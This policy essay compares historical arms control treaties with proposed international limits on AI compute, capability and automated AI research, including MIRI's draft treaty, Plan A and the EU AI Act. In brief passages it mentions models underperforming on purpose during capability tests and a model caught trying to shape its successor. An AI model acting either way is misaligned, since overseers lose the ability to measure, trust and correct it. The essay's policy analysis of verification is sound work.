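People disagree about whether comparing AI to nuclear weapons helps. In 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that the most advanced AI projects would need an inspectorate like the IAEA. The same year, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House argued that the nuclear model would not work for AI. Anthropic's remark that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo supports their view. Several arms control treaties have also collapsed in the past decade. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control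 for Emerging Technologies*, reports that sceptics think arms control is no longer useful because adversaries can't be trusted, while advocates think the dangerous competition is a reason for more of it.

The comparison is more useful case by case, because the treaties failed in different ways and some failures depended on facts about ships or bombs that aren't true of software.

### Battleships, cruisers and carriers

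In February 1922 the five largest naval powers signed a treaty in Washington to stop a race in battleships. The treaty limited quantity by capping each country's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), and it limited quality by forbidding any capital ship above 35,000 tons or with guns above 16 inches (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

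| Country | Capital ships, total tons | Ships of the maximum size | Aircraft carriers, total tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors, but battleships are hard to hide, and the five powers that signed it started almost no new ones for about ten years. The treaty limited other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but did not limit how many a country could build. Navies responded by building cruisers right up to those limits. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, names the *Pensacola* as the first American "treaty cruiser". Britain, the United States and Japan did not agree on totals for cruisers until 1930.

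The rivalry also moved to aircraft carriers. According to a U.S. Navy history, the battleship allowances were mostly full and the carrier allowances mostly empty, and the treaty let each country convert two unwanted capital ships into large carriers. The United States converted the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which both later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Navies would surely have built carriers without a treaty, but by limiting battleships, the dominant weapon of 1922, the treaty gave them a reason to invest in the carriers that would succeed them.

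Definitions caused trouble too. The 1922 treaty counted a ship as a carrier only if it weighed more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryujo* to weigh less. The next treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, brought small carriers under the rules. The parties also had to agree on how to measure a ship's weight. Their measure left out fuel, and designers worked hard to save weight elsewhere. A cap in H100-equivalents would need a similarly careful definition, because a chip's speed depends on the number format it uses.

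The tonnage totals resemble a compute cap, and the 35,000-ton maximum resembles a limit on the size of one training run. The cruisers are the most useful comparison, because a capability cap with no limit on compute would let the imagined laboratory run any number of agents just below the cap, much as navies could build any number of 10,000-ton cruisers. The problem would be worse with AI, since a laboratory with spare chips can start another thousand copies of a model in minutes, while a cruiser took years to build.

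The treaty also barred signatories from building oversized warships for other countries and from giving or selling their own warships to foreign navies. In peacetime, owners of merchant ships could prepare them for war only by strengthening decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. These rules were reasonable for ships, because a liner with a few guns is a poor warship. But the chips a hospital uses can be just as good for AI research as those in an AI laboratory.

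Japan eventually refused to accept a smaller total tonnage than Britain and the United States, and walked out of the talks for the next treaty. In 1936 Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty that didn't limit total tonnage. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, sorts ships into classes by weight, guns and sometimes speed. Limits on quality were easier to agree on because they didn't rank the countries. China would probably object to a freeze on chip stocks for much the same reason that Japan objected to tonnage ratios. It is hard to say whether the 1936 limits would have lasted, because war broke out three years later.

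### Launchers and warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced an interim agreement in May 1972, usually called SALT I, that limited the number of missile launchers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building additional fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972 (quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*). Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, so neither needed inspectors to check.

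But both countries were learning to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile. The number of warheads is

warheads = launchers × warheads per missile

and SALT I limited only the launchers. A country with 1,000 launchers could go from 1,000 warheads to 3,000 by fitting three to each missile, without digging a single new silo. The article *Post-Helsinki Arms Control* calls SALT I a "noteworthy failure" because innovation continued unchecked, including in accuracy. That is a little harsh, as the freeze did limit the number of silos. A compute cap has the same weakness, though, because algorithms can still improve.

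SALT II, signed in June 1979, also limited missiles with multiple warheads. It allowed each country 1,320 launchers for these missiles, with bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles counted toward the total, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. This limit was harder to check because a satellite can't see how many warheads are inside a closed silo.

The negotiators answered with a counting rule, set out in the State Department's *SALT II* (1979). If either side had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more separately aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, even if the type had also flown with one warhead, as the Soviet RS-18 had. Similarly, if a launcher had ever contained or fired such a missile, all launchers of its type counted, except those used for testing and training. The treaty also named two areas of the Soviet Union,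 Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where every launcher for intercontinental missiles counted towards the total.

An AI agreement could borrow this rule. If any copy of a model had ever passed a set research test, with any tools, the agreement would treat every copy of that model, and every model fine-tuned from it, as able to do AI research. Failures on other attempts wouldn't change this. The rule would help because a low score proves little, and inspectors would need only one good result, from any source.

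The rule worked for missiles partly because flight tests are visible. A missile has to travel thousands of kilometres, and the other side can track it and record its radio signals. SALT II also forbade encrypting those signals when that would impede verification. A laboratory, by contrast, can test a model without anyone outside knowing. But to get much benefit from a model's research ability, the laboratory has to use the model for research, and the logs of that work are evidence of the ability. Inspectors with access to the logs could apply a counting rule without running many tests of their own.

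Exemptions would be harder to set for AI models than for bombers. SALT II exempted an aircraft of a listed bomber type if visible differences showed that it couldn't perform a bomber's mission. The Soviet Union had six months from the treaty's entry into force to give such differences to 31 Myasishchev aircraft that it used as tankers. A weakened model has no such visible differences, and the file for a harmless medical assistant looks much like the file for a model that can do AI research. Counting would also be harder, because the RS-18 missile had no civilian use, while thousands of hospitals and offices could hold copies of a popular model.

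President Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay considering SALT II, and the treaty never entered into force. But START I (text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor) kept its counting rule, assigning each new type of missile the largest number of warheads it had carried in any flight test.

### A limit on explosive power

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 is probably the closest precedent for a cap on model ability. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

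van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe how they arrived at this number. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and before the Soviets could reply, Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary insisted on it. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three. The highest number probably won because it interfered least with American weapons. An AI threshold could easily end up just above whatever the strongest laboratory already needs.

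The 150-kiloton limit on weapons tests didn't apply until April 1976. Until then, both countries could test prototypes of their next warheads, and the American prototypes had two to seven times the permitted yield. The delay also allowed time for a companion treaty that set the same limit for each peaceful nuclear explosion, such as one used for excavation. Without that treaty, either country could have called a weapons test an engineering project. Applying one limit to every purpose sacrificed little because there was hardly any demand for peaceful explosions, and the United States had set off its last one in 1973. A capability cap on every AI model, whatever its purpose, would close the same loophole but sacrifice far more useful applications.

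Each side estimated the other's yields from the seismic waves. The basic relationship was

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for local geology

where A and B are constants worked out from tests of known yield (here A has nothing to do with algorithms). The Americans had mostly learned these constants in Nevada, where hot rock absorbs much of the energy. The colder rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits waves better, so a Soviet bomb looked larger than an equal American one. The Americans had reason to expect this. In 1965 they exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, and the Nevada formula put it at 300.

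When the limit took effect, the US Air Force began to report Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration complained privately, and the Soviet government rejected the complaints. In 1977 a scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula for estimating the size of tests needed a correction, but it chose one about half as large as the data supported, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. As a result, Soviet tests just under the limit still looked like violations. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches.

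Americans disagreed about the correction. Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presents it as a way to avoid confronting the Soviet Union by making tests of around 300 kilotons look legal. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blame the accusations of Soviet violations on a failure to account for geology. The evidence favours Evernden and Marsh. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in its *Executive Summary* that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could appear to exceed the limit, depending on the method. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit.

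Officials also misused the random error. They said the estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Some took this to prove that the Soviets could safely test at 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or below, and about the same chance of being measured at over 600. Combining Z independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of K, reduces the random error to a factor of K^(1/√Z), so three methods with a factor of 2 give a combined factor of about 1.5.

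The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions on the spot, with a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens gives the yield. In a joint experiment in Nevada in 1988, this method measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while Soviet seismic instruments put it at 140. The two governments ratified the treaty on 11 December 1990, after the joint experiments, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. New rules provided for closer measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons.

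van der Vink and Paine conclude that verification was never the main obstacle. In their account, opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty because they wanted testing to continue. The treaty already had a clause that tolerated one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, and it didn't prevent the accusations. Negotiators of a capability cap should expect the same. A margin of error in an AI test will be useful to anyone who wants the agreement to fail.

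Governments would measure model ability less well than they measured nuclear tests. A model can perform below its ability when it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise with explosions. Seismologists also had a physical law and could correct their formula with bombs of known yield, but nobody can supply a model whose true research ability is known. The nearest equivalent would be for both governments to test the same openly released models and compare scores, which would at least reveal differences between their methods. For nuclear tests, the Office of Technology Assessment suggested starting with a limit of 10 kilotons, which existing methods could monitor, and lowering it with experience while building a network meant for 1 or 2 kilotons. A cap on model ability would have to rise instead if models keep reaching the top scores on tests.

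### Weapons defined by their purpose

Some qualitative limits depend on what a weapon is for. About sixty governments tried to set such limits at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932. They agreed in principle to restrict especially offensive weapons and asked committees of experts to identify them.

The experts couldn't agree on which weapons were offensive, and each country mostly classed its own as defensive. Britain and the United States considered battleships defensive and submarines offensive, while countries with weaker fleets tended to argue the reverse. Delegates also disagreed about how heavy a tank had to be to count as offensive. Germany left the conference in October 1933, and no treaty followed.

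The committees could not decide on technical grounds which weapons were "offensive", because the same tank can defend a border or cross it. The naval negotiators of 1922 had avoided this question by limiting the calibre of guns, which is measured in inches. A ban on "dangerous" AI research would invite the same kind of dispute, because a laboratory could call its work safety research and its government might well agree.

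The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that a rule about purpose can work better than this. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks may therefore keep chlorine, but an army may not put it in shells. The ban covers new poisons even before governments add them to the convention's lists. That is an advantage for AI, where a list of forbidden methods would soon be out of date.

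This is the best precedent for a use restriction. The condition about quantity is especially worth copying. If the imagined laboratory assigned 20,000 H100-equivalents to a project that sorts medical notes, inspectors could object to the quantity without establishing anyone's intent.

The comparison with chemical weapons is weaker in other respects. Inspectors can weigh chemicals and take samples, and nerve agents leave traces in soil and blood. A finished AI model contains no similar evidence that an AI agent suggested an idea used to build it. Chemical companies also gain almost nothing from making nerve gas, so most of the industry has no reason to cheat. AI companies make their money from better AI, and an agreement would forbid the work their investors most want them to do.

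The convention also gives every member the right to demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any site in another member's territory. The accused country can't refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's executive council can stop the inspection. No member has ever used this right. A government that accuses another may have to reveal what its spies know, will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and may face an inspection in return. Investigators looked into chemical attacks in Syria through special missions instead. If an AI agreement relied on challenge inspections, members might never request one, so routine visits and random checks seem a safer foundation.

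### Centrifuges and what Iran learned from them

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited quantity, quality and research. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it to separate out the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reactors typically use uranium enriched to a few per cent, and weapons use uranium enriched to about 90%. EEAS's *Annex I* sets out the deal's main limits.

| What the deal limited | Limit | Duration | Closest AI equivalent |
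|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 5,060, all of the oldest type | 10 years | Compute cap |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years | Capability cap |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg | 15 years | None, because models copy freely |
| Tests of new centrifuges with uranium | Four named types, in small numbers | 10 years | Limit on research compute |

The Iran nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a weapon, and its limits reinforced one another. Fewer centrifuges would slow enrichment, and a smaller stockpile, enriched only slightly, would leave more enrichment to do. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran gave up 98% of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, about two-thirds of its total.

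The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb fell from a year to a couple of months. CSIS points out that Iran could reverse much of this by diluting the uranium and removing the centrifuges. But Iran could not unlearn how to enrich uranium to 60% or run advanced centrifuges.

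Some of that knowledge came from research the deal allowed. Iran could test the IR-6 centrifuge as long as it mixed the enriched and depleted uranium back together afterwards. Voûte and Lincy (2021) found in *Beyond the IR-1* that by August 2021 Iran was using 164 of these machines to produce uranium enriched up to 60%. They estimate that the old IR-1 does about 0.8 units of enrichment work a year, and Iran claims 10 for the IR-6. On those figures, about 400 IR-6s could replace all 5,060 IR-1s the deal permitted. Experts have put the output of two earlier types at half to two-thirds of what Iran claimed, and if the IR-6 achieves only half, Iran would need about 800. Either way, better centrifuges could make a secret plant much smaller and easier to hide, and better algorithms would do the same for a secret data centre.

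Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, has said that a "linear return to 2015 is no longer possible" (Crisis Group). Israeli and US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 didn't change this. Grossi said they had set the programme back significantly, but added, "You cannot undo the knowledge that you have" (Daily Sabah, *Iran can't 'disinvent' nuclear tech, may soon resume enrichment*).

The Iran nuclear deal could also limit research at a physical stage that AI research lacks. Iran could keep designing new centrifuges by computer simulation, even at universities, and needed a joint commission's approval only to build a prototype for mechanical testing. This was a sensible place for the limit because inspectors can find a physical prototype. In AI research, the experiments themselves run on computers, and a successful one may already produce the finished product. The closest equivalent to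 a prototype is a training run large enough to show whether an idea works at scale, so a limit on research compute could require approval at that point. The deal did ban one kind of calculation outright, the simulation of nuclear explosive devices, but its annex gives no specific way to check compliance.

Inspectors can also no longer check much of what remains of Iran's nuclear programme. Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites since June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). They have never been inside an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared that year (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). A government that attacked a rival's data centres to enforce an AI agreement would probably face the same problem. The attack would destroy chips that inspectors could count,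 but the rival would keep its algorithms and have good reason to expel the inspectors.

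## How could the three limits be combined?

The Iran nuclear deal limited centrifuges, enrichment and research at the same time, and most proposals for an AI agreement also combine limits, usually in layers. A limit on something inspectors can measure easily, such as training compute, determines which developers they examine. A capability test determines those developers' duties, and a use restriction applies to the work that causes concern.

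The main reason for this order is to limit the number of staff needed. If developers trained 1,000 general models a year and inspectors studied each one as closely as METR studied Anthropic, they would need about 600 full-time staff. If they studied only the 20 models trained with the most compute, they would need 12.

Before a training run starts, when there is no model to test, the developer also knows roughly how much compute the run will need. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) therefore recommend using compute as an "initial filter" to decide which developers must notify a regulator and have their models tested. Compute is only a rough guide to a model's ability and an even rougher guide to its danger, so they would generally use the test results to decide which precautions are ultimately necessary. A regulator could require some precautions at the compute threshold,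 provided it could drop them later.

### The European Union's presumption

The European Union's AI Act already has the first two layers. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model counts as a "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data. These other grounds matter for a model that became strong through distillation, because it might never reach 10^25 FLOP. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons, according to the text of the law reproduced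 by Hannes Snellman.

The second route has been slow to start. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported in February that the Commission had moved the designation criteria down its list of priorities. The scientific panel of 60 independent experts had only recently met for the first time when 1848 published *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* in the summer. So far, most cases have probably been decided on the compute figure. The Act also lacks the third layer, a limit on using models for AI research.

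### MIRI's ban on large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty of 2025, would use compute to ban some training runs as well as to select others for review. It would ban any new run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using these, but further training of any existing model would be limited to 10^23 FLOP.

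Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, bring it into a declared site and register it. A cluster of exactly 16 H100s would reach the 10^22 threshold in about a week, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident.

An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve a monitored run in writing before it could start. They would see the code and data, and the run could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. MIRI would prefer to base the ban itself on ability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The technical body could also exempt safe uses, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10^24 FLOP.

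The draft also restricts research into better training methods, training outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. MIRI considers this regrettable but necessary, because it estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued for four years, the 10^24 limit would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^22 to keep models at the same level. The largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.2, so inspectors would have to monitor home computers.

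MIRI's draft is weakest on existing models. When MIRI wrote it, those models did not obviously speed up AI research, so the draft focuses on preventing new training. MIRI warns that once a model can substantially automate AI development, an agreement must control inference too. METR's finding that AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that models are close to that point or already past it. The draft's research ban would cover work done by agents, but MIRI expects that work to be much harder to check than new training.

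### Plan A's rising ceiling

According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's international plan would also start with a pause on all new training runs. Countries would declare their compute and negotiate the terms for resuming training. Plan A would let AI improve under supervision, whereas MIRI would keep its halt in place for decades if necessary.

*Introducing Plan A* describes a plan in which the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace nearly all the existing ones. The chips would go to data centres that both countries could audit, using monitoring technology that Alexander thinks would take one or two years to prepare. Existing companies would keep training and selling models there, under a capability ceiling that the two countries would raise together. Progress would stop in the mid-2030s, when models were about as capable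 as the most brilliant people. For roughly the next ten years, those models would work on alignment and other problems before anyone built superintelligence.

The plan also calls for a ban on rapid "intelligence explosions" driven by automated AI research. An interview with its lead author, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, lists this ban as the first of the plan's four principles. Publicly released models are meant to be bad at AI research. The plan therefore combines a compute rule, a capability cap and a restriction on research, though total compute keeps growing.

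Alexander argues against a longer halt because the agreement could collapse, a secret project could catch up, and the world would wait longer for AI's help with dangers such as engineered pandemics. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, goes further and argues that a slowdown enforced by harsh, uniform compute caps would be only a modest improvement on no slowdown. Such caps would slow safety research along with everything else. The same author gives a well-executed ten-year version of Plan A a 95% chance of leading to a great future. But that figure assumes good execution, and the disagreement is largely about whether two rival governments could manage it.

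### Limits that wait for a trigger

Other designs leave most research alone until a specified trigger is met. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines now, specifying what level of ability or risk triggers a response, how much human oversight automated research needs, and how a company would move chips and researchers to other work while staying in business. Nobody would have to commit to the guidelines in advance. IFP values them mainly as practice for responding to a sudden jump in ability, and it also wants the United States to develop similar guidelines with China. A conditional rule might also attract people who doubt that automation will speed up progress, since they can accept a trigger they never expect anyone to reach.

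*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with a firmer commitment. Government AI safety institutes would test each model above a compute threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings. Private auditors would examine the developer's security and management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the developer's government would have to ensure that development paused.

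This treaty's standard of proof is hard to apply, because the institutes must be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, yet the UK's institute has stated that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty could therefore pause almost every frontier model or almost none, depending on how strict the institutes are. Security clearances may also limit each institute to testing models from its own country, so rival governments would have to accept one another's results.

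Forethought would regulate far fewer models, because its limits depend on a developer's aim as well as on compute. An international project would have a monopoly on large training runs meant to automate AI research or produce another potentially catastrophic technology. Either companies would need permission for every large run, or they could proceed without it and be punished if the resulting model meaningfully improved the automation of AI research. Forethought regards the first version as more restrictive and the second as riskier. For agreements between governments, requiring permission seems better, because punishment would come only after a dangerous model exists.

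The AI Futures Project has a separate three-stage proposal for the United States. It would start with a temporary pause, followed by either the 70/25 allocation rule or the nine-month wait before a model may help with research. The last stage would set limits based on each company's estimated risk.

| Design | What brings a developer under the rules | What triggers stricter duties | What the duties limit |
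|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10^22 FLOP, or more than 16 H100-equivalents | Training above 10^24 FLOP, or worrying abilities in a smaller run | New training, and research on AI methods and chips |
| Plan A | Owning AI chips | A capability ceiling that both countries raise together | Training, and the research ability of public models |
| AI Futures Project, US proposal | Being a frontier company | A government decision to begin, then estimated risk | All capability work, then compute shares or research use, then risk |
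| IFP | Being a frontier company | Automated research above an agreed level of risk | The risky research, with its chips and staff moving elsewhere |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A compute threshold set by safety institutes | Unacceptable risk in an audit | Development of that model |
| Forethought | A high compute threshold | An aim of automating AI research or producing another catastrophic technology | That training, outside an international project |

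### American bills that depend on ability

No US law yet ties duties to a model's ability in this way. According to Hashim and colleagues, three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress on 4 December 2026, and none had become law. The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

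Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a model is released. For automated research, that approval comes late, because a laboratory can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

The draft SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would limit capability growth. Such limits fit the worry about runaway research better than a fixed ceiling does, but measuring growth takes two scores, each with its own error. Suppose the limit is 10 points a year and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The error in the difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a company that actually gained 10 points could easily appear to have gained 3 or 17.

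IFP reports that the AI Incident Reporting Act, a smaller bill introduced in June, would require a report if an internal model, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Read literally, "unprompted" could exclude a model that speeds up research only when staff tell it to, which is how laboratories mostly use their agents.

### A laboratory crosses the line

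Suppose the United States and China have agreed on these invented rules. The imagined laboratory may own at most 50,000 H100-equivalents, and it now uses 20,000 of them to serve customers. It must declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP and let inspectors test the model at fixed points. Research machines may run only models on an allowlist. The trigger is a score of 100 on a set of AI research tasks, and a single test has a random error of 5 points.

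On a Monday, Model C scores 104 three-quarters of the way through training. The agreement ties the first duties to the score, so nobody has to decide anything that day. The laboratory stops the run, stores the unfinished model and gives inspectors its hash. It informs its government and the joint inspectorate within 24 hours. The laboratory keeps Model C off the research machines, where agents continue with Model B, which scored 92.

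Over the next two weeks, a panel of American, Chinese and independent testers gives Model C four more tests, some of them after further training to bring out hidden ability. Under a rule the governments fixed beforehand, the duties lapse only if the average of the four scores is below 95. The duties would therefore stay at an average of 97, even though the trigger allows that score. The governments chose the lower figure because weak testing makes scores too low more often than too high. Model C averages 101, with a random error of 2.5 points, so the duties stay.

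The laboratory now has a month to raise its customers' share to 70%, which means moving 15,000 chips out of research. It can't buy replacements, because it has reached the compute cap. Inspectors count the chips, compare the hashes of models on the research machines with the allowlist, check a random sample of the agents' activity records, and use bills and network traffic to confirm that the customers are real.

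Deciding how the duties end is harder. Under MIRI's draft, either country can refuse to let a monitored run start, but either can also veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including an order to pause, so a government could protect its own laboratory from a pause. In the example, the pause lasts until both governments agree to lift it. This prevents a government from protecting its laboratory but lets a rival block Model C forever, so the agreement also needs a final date. After nine months the laboratory may finish training Model C and add it to the research allowlist, unless the panel has identified a specific danger that the laboratory hasn't fixed. The laboratory can end the duties sooner by weakening the model until it passes new tests, or by convincing the panel that it can monitor and control what the model does.

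### Late triggers and faulty layers

The allowlist in this example protects against a late test, since Model C can't be used for research until inspectors have examined it. But better scaffolding could still take Model B, which is already approved, past the trigger between tests.

Disagreement could delay a trigger even more. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits should begin at about the point where companies would rather fire all their software engineers than give up AI. It also warns that by the time people agree AI has reached this point, it may have passed more dangerous ones. The dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold shows how this could happen. The project's members disagree about whether to impose strict limits today, but all favour starting moderate ones now so that governments learn how to run them. MIRI proposes stopping before any trigger,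 which avoids the delay but gives up the benefits of better general models in the meantime.

Layers can also make a system look more reliable than it is. If each layer catches 90% of the violations it examines, three independent layers that each check every developer would miss only one violation in a thousand. But in most of these designs, each layer examines only what the previous one passes on to it, so a violation escapes if any one layer misses it, and the system catches only about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). For example, a model trained in a secret data centre never reaches the capability test, however good the test is. Randomly testing some models below the compute threshold and rewarding whistleblowers would help, because neither depends on the first layer.

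That filter also goes out of date. Proposed thresholds for international agreements already range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Heim and Koessler explain that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, but that regulators may want to raise it if models above it prove harmless or if cheaper compute brings many small developers under the rule. They would count only pretraining, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total. This was reasonable in 2024 but is harder to defend now that reinforcement learning explains much of the difference between some models. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. A model pretrained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European figure, could therefore perform like one trained with 3 × 10^25 or more.

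Someone therefore needs the power to change the thresholds quickly. The AI Act gives this power to the Commission. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body change thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

### Who settles a disagreement?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. It cites an episode from the plan's own story, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method, while Chinese regulators think it is fine. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The critique objects that international agreements exist to replace this sort of contest. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a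 dispute procedure meant to keep power alone from deciding the outcome. The lack of a procedure matters more in Plan A because each country could destroy much of the other's compute. Violations may also be harder to establish than a missile launch, which radar can detect, because only experts may be able to recognize a dangerous training method, and they may disagree.

One of the plan's authors replies that the group debated how much structure to impose and deliberately left most of it open. This author thinks openness about research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came, and says the group would welcome a better procedure. The critic answers that governments won't sign without one. The critic seems right, although a simple rule that disputed work stops until governments settle the matter might be enough,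 because neither side would then gain by delaying. Friedman adds that the plan's authors give it only a 3–15% chance of happening.

### Limiting risk directly

The AI Futures Project thinks the ideal rule, if governments could run it well, would be a limit on outside assessors' estimates of catastrophic risk. The assessors would have the same access as employees, and the government would combine their estimates using the same weights for every company. If each of three companies stayed at the group's example limit of about 1% a month for a dangerous period of 18 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. The group admits that this is enormously high. US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure in at most one of every billion flight hours. The limit would also have to fall if the slowdown worked, because a longer dangerous period raises the total risk, which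 reaches 66% over 36 months at the same monthly limit.

The case for this approach is that fixed caps don't reward safer choices. A company that switches to a method ten times less efficient but much easier to monitor gets no credit under a compute cap, and neither does one that withdraws a model it has caught trying to shape its successor. Under a risk limit, both choices would leave the company more room to continue. A risk limit would also be strictest late in the process, when the group most wants a delay.

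But the method is unproven. METR's Frontier Risk Report, the nearest existing example, gives no numerical estimate of risk. An assessment of one company's next few months could also overlook the danger that a rival steals the company's model, and would give the company little reason to fund safety research whose benefits come years later. The group would therefore begin with limits on things that auditors can count. It expects an international agreement to allow more time for developing risk limits than an American rule would, because the United States could probably slow down alone for only about a year before China caught up.
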